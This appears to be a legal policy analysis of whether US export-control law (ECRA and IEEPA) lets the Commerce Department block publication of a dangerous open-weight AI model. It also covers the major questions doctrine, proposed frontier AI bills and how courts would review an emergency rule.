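An item under ECRA is a commodity, software or technology. Weights are plainly information, but to count as technology they must be "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. Commerce therefore has to say which item the weights are necessary for, so Mayer Brown's objection to the June letter applies here too.

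One possible answer is hacking software, since Commerce already controls some technology for developing it. But skilled people write such software without AI, so the weights are useful for developing it but not necessary.

A better answer is the model itself. A working model consists of a program that does the arithmetic and the weights it uses. The program can't do what the model does without the weights, so they are necessary for using the model. The company could call this circular, because the weights are most of what people mean by "the model". But the program is software in its own right, and Congress wrote that technology "includes" such information, which leaves room for close cases.

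The EAR use "required" instead of "necessary" and define it as the part of a technology peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. That definition fits weights well, because the same program with different weights may be unable to break into a computer system. The EAR's definition of technology also mentions "models", but Mayer Brown notes that this wording dates to at least 1996, long before today's AI.

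Commerce can also point to the AI Diffusion Rule, in which it listed the weights of advanced closed models as technology. It exempted open weights for policy reasons, not for lack of power, and when it later deleted the entry, it did not concede that the statute had never allowed the control. A practice that BIS adopted seven years after ECRA and never enforced has limited weight under *Skidmore*, but Commerce probably has the better reading of the statute on this point.

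Commerce would lose little authority if a judge classified the weights as software rather than technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS does not count it as an export when a foreigner inside the United States receives object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A court could treat weights the same way. But an open release also sends the file abroad, which is an export whether the file is software or technology.

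### Whether posting weights is an "export"

ECRA defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. A download by someone in another country fits the first part. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), says BIS has long treated making software available for download outside the United States as an export. A judge would probably give BIS's view some weight because the agency has held it consistently and since before this emergency.

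The company could reply that Commerce adopted a special definition of "export" in the 1990s to cover posting encryption code online. Commerce would hardly have needed one if the ordinary meaning already covered posting. That inference is reasonable, but agencies often write definitions to remove doubt.

The company might also rely on a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a "release," because it does not reveal the technology. A file that nobody has yet downloaded arguably gives only potential access. But someone abroad would probably download a widely awaited model within minutes, and ECRA's penalties also cover attempts.

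The company's strongest textual argument is that ECRA does not cover releasing weights to Americans within the United States. The statute covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which take place inside a foreign country. None of these terms covers a developer in California giving a file to a hospital in Ohio. But the example rule requires a licence to offer the weights for download, even on a site that admits only verified Americans. A court looking for the best reading of the statute would probably find that this part of the rule exceeds Commerce's power.

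Commerce could fix the problem by limiting the rule to downloads available to foreign persons. The narrower rule would still stop Friday's release, because anyone can access an open website. The company could answer that a court should want clearer language from Congress before letting an agency require licenses for publication on this scale.

### Remote access to a hosted model

Commerce's reading is weaker when a company keeps the weights on its own server and sells the model's answers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. It also told companies in several opinions that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export, provided the users cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer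 Brown reports that the industry has relied heavily on three of these opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that they were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

Under *Skidmore*, that history counts against a new claim of power over remote access. It also supports control of open weights, because BIS based its distinction on whether the user can download the software.

The government's best argument for treating access as a release is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Harvard Law Review questions whether this is enough. With great effort, engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code too, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive, though successful distillation produces a working imitation of the model rather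 than its weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was more cautious in its November 2026 rule on chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to ship or transfer the chip. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already serving Chinese companies must get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat relies on Commerce's established power over chips, so BIS did not have to claim that renting out a computer is itself an export. But the firm calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier remote access contestable.

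### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS this power directly. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), covers a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location than the item's, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That wording expressly delegates a judgement to the Secretary, the kind of delegation courts must respect under *Loper Bright*.

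The bill was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and an earlier version had stalled there.

Mayer Brown argues that the bill reflects legislators' judgement that BIS needs more authority to control remote access. The House debate supports this. Representative Mike Lawler, the sponsor, said that under current laws and regulations "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", which he called a major loophole.

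The usual reply is that unpassed bills prove little. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court called a failed proposal a particularly dangerous basis for interpreting an earlier statute, partly because legislators may reject a change they think the law already contains. One chamber's view in 2026 is also poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Supporters also have not all described the gap in the same way. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that ECRA does not "explicitly" address remote access, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says the bill would "clarify" BIS's authority.

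The reply is sound, but it doesn't save the government's position on remote access, because BIS's own opinions support the same conclusion as the bill and are much better evidence.

The bill changes little for open weights. It addresses foreigners who use an item remotely, whereas downloading the weights gives them a copy. A court could conclude that Commerce needs new legislation to control access to Fable 5 but can already control an open release.

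### Single outputs as exports

A single answer from a model can also be controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that whether information is controlled depends on its content, not on whether a person or a machine wrote it. Instructions for making a controlled radar part would be one example. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers on several categories of weapons. In response to ordinary questions, without jailbreaks, every model produced information in at least one category that would probably fall under the State Department's arms export rules. The test did not establish that the answers were correct, because nobody built anything from them.

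The exclusion for published information may not protect the developer, even though models learn largely from public text. Just Security gives two good reasons for doubt. A model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and a private answer to one user is not publication.

The article treats the company that runs a closed model as the exporter because it decides who gets access. It leaves aside open-weight models, which fit the theory poorly. When someone in Brazil runs a downloaded model on a Brazilian computer, no answer leaves the United States, and the developer does not know that anyone asked a question. Commerce would do better to argue that the weights are the export.

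### IEEPA's limit on regulating information

If Version B rests on IEEPA, the government must also show that section 1702(b)(3) of title 50 does not bar it. Since 1988 that provision has denied the President power to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress listed examples such as publications, films and photographs. In 1994 it added newer ones, including compact disks, and made clear that the limit applies regardless of format or means of transmission.

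The best-known test came in 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Commerce listed the services it would ban, starting with downloads from app stores. In *TikTok v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the download ban on September 27, hours before it was due to take effect. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not what people posted. Nichols answered that users exchange videos and photographs across borders through the app, so the ban at least indirectly regulated informational materials.

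A month later, in *Marland v. Trump*, Judge Wendy Beetlestone reached a similar conclusion and blocked the wider set of bans. Three people who made money from TikTok videos had brought that suit. Nichols blocked the remaining bans in December. President Biden revoked the order in June 2021, before any appeals court decided the question. Congress later dealt with TikTok in a separate statute.

These rulings would make it hard for Commerce to avoid the limit by regulating Hugging Face instead of the developer. But the judges were protecting the users' videos and did not hold that the app itself was informational material, so the AI company would still have to show that model weights are.

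Its best argument is that Commerce would have to call weights "information" to bring them within ECRA, and IEEPA protects "information" in any format. The government could answer that the word must have a narrower meaning in IEEPA. Section 4817 of ECRA lets Commerce control emerging technology, which ECRA defines as a kind of information, but also forbids controls on the informational materials that IEEPA protects. If IEEPA protected every technical file, section 4817 would forbid most of the controls it authorizes.

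That answer is strong for Version A under section 4817 but somewhat weaker for IEEPA, which Congress wrote separately and earlier. IEEPA also denies the protection to some exports that the government controls under a 1979 export law. Congress repealed most of that law when it passed ECRA, so the parties could dispute whether this exception now covers exports controlled under ECRA.

The Treasury reads the limit more narrowly. In its view, the protection covers only works that already exist in full at the time of the transaction, and its Iran sanctions exclude software subject to the EAR from that protection. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the case of an engineer convicted over dealings with Iran that included software, the Third Circuit applied Chevron and accepted the requirement that a work already exist. *Loper Bright* left the results of such cases in place, but a court outside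 the Third Circuit would now decide the question without deferring to the Treasury. The company's finished weights would meet the requirement in any case. The software exclusion is a bigger obstacle, and without Chevron the Treasury would have to persuade a judge that the exclusion reads the statute correctly.

### How much *Loper Bright* helps a challenger

Donohue cautions against overstating the immediate effect of *Loper Bright* on national security law. Relatively few national security cases reached a Chevron analysis, because most were about procedure or whether a court could hear the case. A case about model weights would be less typical, since it would depend on whether Commerce has the power to restrict their release. In Version B, where the APA applies, the judge would have to choose the best reading of the statute, which would be a real advantage for the company compared with the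 law before 2024.

Version A gives the company much less. Roberts based his ruling on section 706, which ECRA makes inapplicable. The company could point out that he also relied on the Constitution and on *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), which made it the courts' duty to say what the law is. That should stop the government from reviving Chevron for ECRA. But to win an ultra vires claim, the company would still have to show that Commerce violated a clear and mandatory prohibition. A judge could think the company's reading of "export" was the better one and still have to rule for Commerce. In that respect, Version A would be harder to challenge than an ordinary rule was under Chevron, when an agency's reading at least had to be permissible.

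The legal position would change if the government prosecuted the company for posting the weights. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Apel* (2014) that it had never held that courts owe deference to the government's reading of a criminal statute, and that principle does not depend on the APA. The company could then ask a judge to decide what "export" means without deferring to the government, but only after publishing the model and risking a conviction.

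## The major questions doctrine and new power over AI models

Even if a judge agreed that posting weights online is an export, Commerce could lose because of the scale of the power it claimed. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and a plausible reading of a statute's general words is not enough. Between 2021 and 2023 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop three pandemic measures and a climate regulation. In February 2026 it struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, but only three justices relied on the doctrine, and they left open how it applies to other powers that involve foreign affairs.

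### What makes a question major

The Court has never listed criteria for when the major questions doctrine applies. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Major Questions Doctrine Gets Shape* (2026) says judges had seemed free to use the doctrine whenever they liked, "since just about everything is a major question". In practice, the Court's opinions repeatedly consider four factors: the size of the claimed power, the novelty of its use, whether Congress has declined to grant it, and whether the subject lies outside the agency's field.

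*Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) involved the first three. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had banned evictions across most of the country to slow the spread of COVID-19. It relied on a 1944 law that lets officials make regulations to prevent the spread of disease. Officials had mostly used that law for quarantines and for animals that carry infections. Congress had passed its own eviction ban in 2020 and later extended the agency's ban once, but did not extend it again. As a measure of the ban's economic impact, the Court cited the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in rental aid. It also suggested that the agency's reading of the law would let it order free grocery deliveries for the sick. A court may therefore consider all the power that an agency's reading would create, not only the rule being challenged.

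*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned emission limits that power companies could meet only by moving from coal to gas and renewable energy. The Environmental Protection Agency had based the limits on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act that required it to find the "best system of emission reduction". Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected similar schemes. The agency had told Congress that forecasting trends across the electricity system took expertise the agency had not traditionally needed.

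*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a 2003 law that let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules during a national emergency. The Secretary used it to cancel about $430 billion of debt. The majority first held that "modify" means a modest change, then cited the doctrine as further support. The Court rejected the government's argument that courts should read an emergency law generously because Congress writes such laws to deal with events it can't foresee.

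The same six justices who formed the majority in *Nebraska* had also decided the other two cases, each time over three dissents.

### *NFIB v. OSHA* and the emergency vaccine rule

The closest precedent to the example rule is *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, had issued an emergency rule without taking comments first. OSHA's statute lets it issue an "emergency temporary standard", which takes effect on publication and is exempt from the APA's rulemaking procedure. OSHA must find that workers face a grave danger from harmful agents or new hazards, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The emergency standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which OSHA has six months to issue. Before the pandemic, OSHA had used this power nine times in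 about fifty years.

On November 5, 2021, OSHA ordered employers with at least 100 workers to require either COVID-19 vaccination or a weekly test and a mask. The rule covered about 84 million people. The Fifth Circuit suspended it, and the Sixth Circuit voted 2–1 to lift the suspension. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to suspend it again, and OSHA withdrew the rule later that month.

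The majority held that OSHA probably lacked the power to issue the rule at all. It did not fault OSHA for skipping comment, because the statute allowed that. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, the majority reasoned that the statute lets the Labor Secretary set "workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures". People catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sports events as well as at work, so the majority considered it a general risk of life. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *The OSHA Mandate Decision and the Sixth Circuit* summarises the majority's point that OSHA cannot use the workplace "as a proxy for protecting the entire country". The majority added that OSHA had never imposed such a mandate before and that the Senate had voted to disapprove this one.

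The three dissenters thought the statute's words covered the virus because it is a harmful agent and a new hazard, it spreads easily in shared workplaces, and nothing in the statute excludes a danger that people also face elsewhere. This reading is strong and might well have won without the major questions doctrine. The majority required more than a good fit with the text because the rule covered so many people and reached so far into their private lives.

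The Court left room for narrower OSHA rules, such as rules for laboratories that handle the virus or for unusually crowded workplaces. The majority objected that lifeguards faced the same requirements as medics. On the same day, the Court let a vaccine rule for healthcare workers take effect, partly because the health department had long set infection-control conditions for hospitals that take federal money.

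The AI company's lawyers would compare Version A with the OSHA rule. ECRA exempts Commerce from the APA's rulemaking procedure much as OSHA's statute exempted OSHA, and that exemption did not help OSHA once the Court doubted its power. The lawyers would add that Commerce was using export controls to decide what Americans may publish to one another.

### The tariff ruling

President Trump declared two national emergencies in 2025, one over illegal drugs and one over trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. IEEPA lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of property in which foreigners have an interest. Several small businesses and 12 states sued. On February 20, 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

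Chief Justice Roberts, writing for all six justices, relied on an ordinary reading of the statute. IEEPA lists nine things a President may do to a transaction, including block, prevent and prohibit it, and raising revenue is not among them. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and "regulate" in IEEPA applies to exports as well as imports, so reading the word to include taxes would make IEEPA partly unconstitutional.

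The six justices disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine. Roberts also relied on it, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in doing so. The three noted that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly fifty years. The government had said that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support international agreements worth $15 trillion, far more than the sums in earlier cases. Roberts added that when Congress delegates its tariff power, it uses words such as "duty", often caps the rate or the duration, and requires steps such as an investigation first.

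Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation led to the same result. Gorsuch found that hard to reconcile with their earlier dissents, which read broad words broadly. Kagan and Sotomayor had dissented in all four earlier cases, and Jackson, who joined the Court in 2022, had dissented in the student loan case. Gorsuch's criticism has some force, and Commerce could use it. If the three justices read ECRA as broadly as they read the statutes in those cases, they would probably side with the department.

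Venable (2026), a law firm, describes a deeper disagreement about whether the doctrine is a "clear statement rule" or one interpretive tool among others. If it is a clear statement rule, an agency can have the better reading of a statute and still lose. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of ordinary interpretation, in which a sensible reader doubts that Congress would grant a huge power in vague words. Gorsuch sees it as protecting Congress's lawmaking power. Barrett's version is easier for Commerce to satisfy because context and common sense can make up for unclear text.

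### Emergencies and foreign affairs

The government asked for two exceptions to the doctrine that would have covered nearly any emergency rule on AI. It first argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. Roberts, writing for three justices, answered that the Court had already rejected this argument in the student loan case. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and observed that the first emergency declared under IEEPA, over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force.

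The second exception was for foreign affairs. Justice Kavanaugh defended it in a dissent that Justices Thomas and Alito joined. He had set out the idea earlier, writing only for himself, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about telephone and internet subsidies. He said there that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy, where Congress usually means to give the President "substantial authority and flexibility" and spells out any limits it wants.

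Roberts replied more cautiously here than he had on emergencies. He accepted that the President has some independent power over foreign affairs and that Congress often intends to give the President discretion. But the government had conceded that the President has no independent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and Roberts saw no reason to presume that Congress would delegate that power in vague terms. He expressly left aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

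Export controls fall in the area he left aside. The government would argue that denying dangerous technology to foreign enemies is close to the President's own responsibilities for defence and diplomacy. The company could answer that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, just as it does the power to tax. Both points are sound, so *Learning Resources* does not decide the matter.

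The votes suggest that whether the doctrine applies depends largely on how a judge classifies the rule. If it is a foreign affairs measure, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett might apply the doctrine, because Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would exempt it and the other three justices avoid the doctrine. If it is a domestic rule about publishing software, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito could also apply the doctrine, as they did to the vaccine rule. Trial judges are bound by the decisions on evictions, vaccines, power plants and student loans, but not by Roberts's discussion of the doctrine in the tariff case, because it had only three votes.

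### Applying the four considerations

The example rule looks modest in size. It covers only models with one tested capability, and perhaps three developers have such a model. The company in the example wants to give its model away, so little revenue is at stake compared with the earlier cases. But the company would ask the court to consider how much power the rule implies Commerce has, as the Supreme Court did with the eviction moratorium. If posting a file on an American website is an export because a foreigner might download it, then so is posting almost any program or technical paper, and Commerce could require a licence for each one. The rule's political significance is also harder to dismiss than its cost, because Congress argued so much about AI in 2026.

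The two versions differ in how new the claimed power is. ECRA dates from 2018 and has a section on emerging technologies, so in Version A Commerce would be applying a recent law to the kind of thing Congress had in mind. Commerce also required licences for posting encryption code in the 1990s, and it added the weights of closed models to its export control list in 2025. But it has never enforced a licence requirement for publishing an AI model's weights, and the company would raise that point early.

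Version B is weaker if it rests on IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1977 to deal with foreign threats. The government has one good precedent in the 1996 encryption rules, which restricted Americans who posted their own code and rested on IEEPA because the main export control statute had lapsed in 1994. The tariff ruling also hurts Version B less than it might seem to, because IEEPA expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" exports but never mentions tariffs. However, the same sentence of IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, and the majority described the listed powers as tools for sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans "engaged in foreign commerce". An American who gives a file to a hospital in Ohio is not engaged in foreign commerce. The Defense Production Act would be an even weaker basis, because it dates from 1950 and concerns supplies.

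The number of failed bills overstates how clearly Congress has declined to grant the power. The Senate bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, from the Congress that ended in January 2025, would have created that office inside Commerce but never became law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. This inaction is weaker evidence than the Court had in its earlier major questions cases. Congress had let the eviction ban expire and had rejected emissions schemes several times, and one chamber had voted against the vaccine rule, but neither chamber has voted against controlling open weights. A legislator may also support a new AI bill while believing that ECRA already covers weights, because the bill would add testing, audits and court review.

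The fit with the agency's expertise depends on how Commerce describes the danger. BIS regularly decides which technologies would help a foreign army, and CAISI is also part of Commerce. If Commerce explains in the notice that foreign intelligence services could use the model against the United States, it is doing its usual work. If it focuses on domestic criminals, as it might to show good cause, it describes a domestic safety problem that Congress has not given to BIS. The same facts can therefore support Version B on procedure while weakening the case that Commerce has the power to issue it. Commerce would do best to lead with the foreign threat and use evidence about American hospitals only to show how serious an attack from abroad could be.

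### The best case for each side

The government's best case rests on ECRA. Congress passed it in 2018 after years of debate about losing advanced technology to rivals. It defined "technology" broadly, directed officials to keep looking for new technologies to control, and let them take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law. The majority in *Learning Resources* treated similar language as important, distinguishing an older ruling on import fees partly because the statute there let the President take such action "as he deems necessary", while IEEPA has no similar language. On this view, Commerce is using a recent statute for the purpose Congress intended, because the section was written to cover future technologies and the one being controlled did not exist in 2018.

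The company's best argument is that requiring a license to publish domestically is not an export control, since no term in ECRA covers giving weights to Americans in the United States. A power to license domestic publication would be so important, and would raise such serious First Amendment concerns, that Congress would surely have mentioned it. The "any other action" clause does not help Commerce, because it only lets the department carry out a statute about exports.

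The company has the stronger argument against the rule as written, but the government would have the stronger one if the rule covered only downloads that foreigners can reach. The company could still call that limit a pretext, because the narrower rule would end open release in practice. But export controls often have domestic side effects, and a judge would have trouble holding that a technology is exempt from them because its maker wants to distribute it to everyone at once.

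Rozenshtein's view that export controls suit model weights well is compatible with LawAI's concession that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. ECRA can plausibly support a restriction on one dangerous file even if it can't support a permanent system for approving AI models.

### One model or every open model

A rule for a single model would be the easiest to defend. It would resemble the targeted rules that the Court said OSHA could issue for virus laboratories, and its costs would fall on one developer. But the doctrine does not depend on the form of the restriction. The tariffs, for example, were imposed by presidential order. If Commerce sent a letter like the one to Anthropic before every major release, a court could reasonably treat the letters as a licensing system and ask where Congress had approved it.

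At the other extreme, suppose Commerce required a licence for all open weights above some size. The rule would cover translation tools and medical research models along with the dangerous model, just as OSHA's rule covered lifeguards along with medics. It would change how a large part of the software industry distributes its work, and it would contradict BIS's finding in the AI Diffusion Rule that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. It would probably fail under the doctrine even if it rested on ECRA, unless a court accepted Kavanaugh's exception.

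The example rule is closer to the single model because it uses CAISI's test to define the capability. A short expiry date would help limit the stakes, but it would not answer the objection about power, because Congress, not the agency, set the limits that Roberts found in the tariff statutes.

### When a court can't apply ordinary review

In Version A, the company would have trouble getting a judge to apply the major questions doctrine at all. The doctrine favours the company when the statute is unclear, but an ultra vires claim depends on a clear and mandatory prohibition, so the same lack of clarity would favour Commerce.

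The company would cite *Learning Resources*, where six justices asked whether IEEPA authorised tariffs and did not require the challengers to identify a prohibition. That is a fair point, but the successful challengers had sued in the Court of International Trade, under a statute that gives it authority over tariff disputes. No similar statute covers ECRA disputes. A trial judge would probably follow *NRC v. Texas* and reject an ordinary argument about the agency's authority, so the doctrine would help the company most in Version B, or as a defence if the government tried to punish it for publishing.

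### What a clear authorisation would contain

The tariff statutes that Roberts described are a rough model for a clear law on open weights. Such a law would name publication of the weights and state whether the power covers publication to Americans. It would define the danger, identify the official who must determine that it exists, and limit how long a restriction lasts. The doctrine does not strictly require court review, but review would make it easier to defend a broad power as one Congress had considered.

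According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models) were before Congress on December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

The earliest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, singles out its emergency power as a unique provision. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how that power would work in the July version:

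- The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.
- A provisional order could follow a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too close.
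- A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.
- The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then go to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and the appeals court above it.

An order of this kind could stop Friday's release, and the company would get far more review than ECRA allows. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the hard part of a shutdown law is knowing what evidence triggers it. The July bill is fairly specific about the harm but less specific about the proof required. CAISI's finding that a model can break into software would not by itself show a material risk of a billion-dollar attack, so the Secretary would still need evidence about likely attackers.

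The bill fits open weights less well in other respects. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a smaller model with the same ability would not be covered. The emergency orders bind developers but not hosting sites. The summary lists theft of weights as a safety incident but has no provision on publishing them. A careful drafter would state that "deployment" includes an open release. The bill also would not authorise the example rule, because Commerce would have to issue a separate order to each developer and put its general rules through notice and comment.

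It would even take power away from Commerce, because Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress had passed the July version, the company could argue that the law displaced both versions of the example rule and any emergency letter based on the same danger. The government would reply that an export control aimed at foreign military intelligence rests on a different ground, but that distinction would be weak for a model that could cause a catastrophe in anyone's hands.

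Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas.

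The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Prior approval suits open weights better than an emergency power does, because the decision comes before the upload and officials do not have to discover the danger in time. The Act would also answer the major questions objection most directly, since Congress would have explicitly chosen a licensing system.

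Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. The Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Until then, Commerce would have to judge each open release without the safety standards the rest of the Act would create.

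A separate bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could work for a hosted model like Fable 5, but not for weights that other people have already downloaded.

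## How courts review a hurried rule and what they can order

The APA still applies under Version B, so a judge could review Commerce's evidence and reasoning as well as its authority and procedure. An ultra vires claim under Version A allows much narrower review. But because the release is due on Friday, the judge's first order may matter more than the final judgment.

### Who can sue and over what

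A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would relieve. The developer clearly has standing, because the rule forbids what the developer has announced it will do the next day. So does a hosting site such as Hugging Face, which the rule also binds.

A downstream user, such as a hospital that planned to use the model to find flaws in its own systems, would have more trouble establishing standing because the rule does not regulate it. The hospital would have to show that it would get the model if a court set the rule aside. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emission limits that applied only to car makers, since the limits would probably reduce fuel sales. The hospital could make a similar argument while the company still intended to release the model. If the company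 cancelled the release, the hospital would probably lose standing, because a court that suspended the rule could not also order the company to release the model.

The APA allows suits only over final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Thursday's rule meets both conditions, but CAISI's finding on Monday isn't final because it doesn't require anyone to do anything.

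A careless announcement could start the litigation early. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted on X that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, "effective immediately". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated that post as final agency action in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the Commerce Secretary posted that a company may not release its model, the company could sue that day, and Commerce would have to defend the ban with whatever evidence it had by then.

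### The record and the *State Farm* test

A judge normally reviews a rule by reading the administrative record, which is the material officials had before them when they decided, rather than by holding a trial. For the example rule, the record would be CAISI's test results, the messages between Commerce and the company, and any comments on an earlier draft.

The main test of an agency's reasoning comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Regulators had cancelled a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because manufacturers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. As Donohue sets out the test, a rule is arbitrary if the agency:

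- relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise.

Commerce would be most vulnerable on the second of these. The obvious alternative to a licence requirement is a fixed delay, such as 60 days, during which the company gives the model to software makers so they can repair the flaws it finds. If the company proposed this delay on Tuesday and Commerce did not mention it in Thursday's notice, Commerce would have made much the same mistake as the car regulators. Commerce should also discuss the model's value to defenders and the availability of foreign models in the notice.

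A judge would not expect certainty from three days of work. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld a change to media ownership rules although the agency had little data on how it would affect women and minority owners. The Court said the APA does not generally require agencies to commission their own studies. So Commerce can act on one evaluation if it describes it accurately. Commerce could not write that the model can shut down hospitals if CAISI had tested the model only on a network with no active defenders.

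### Late reasons and secret evidence

The bar on offering new reasons in court also applies to security decisions. The D.C. Circuit enforced it on August 14, 2026, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, a case about a Chinese drone maker that the Pentagon had put on its list of Chinese military companies. In its report, the Pentagon found that DJI contributed to China's defence industry but blacked out its entire explanation for that finding. The trial judge upheld the finding by piecing together facts from elsewhere in the report and from the government's briefs. Judge Garcia (2026) called this a straightforward violation of the rule, since nobody could tell whether officials had relied on those facts.

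The same decision shows how little evidence an agency needs once it has given a reason. DJI also disputed a finding that it received Chinese government help. The court accepted the finding largely because of a news article, which said that centres with DJI's official status received subsidies and tax breaks. DJI's lawyers replied that the company had never received any, but the record contained no evidence to support that claim.

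DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed other companies with the same status. The court answered that an agency does not have to investigate every similar company before it acts against one. An AI developer would therefore gain little by objecting that CAISI had not tested its rivals' models. It would have a much better argument if CAISI had tested a rival's model, found the same ability and allowed its release.

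An agency may also rely on classified evidence. The appeals court sent DJI's case back so that the trial judge could read the unredacted report and decide whether DJI or its lawyers should see any of it. The statute behind that list expressly lets the government show classified material to the judge alone, and so does IEEPA. Commerce would have good reason to withhold some of CAISI's results, because a full account of how the model broke into software could help attackers. Publishing the reasons and withholding only the method would be safer, because a judge with one evening to decide may not want to uphold a ban based on evidence the company's lawyers can't answer.

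Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors on the same list. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) held that constitutional due process entitled Hesai to see the unclassified evidence and reply before the Pentagon listed it. The Pentagon had argued that advance notice might let companies hide their links to the Chinese government, but it had not explained how notice would have let Hesai do so.

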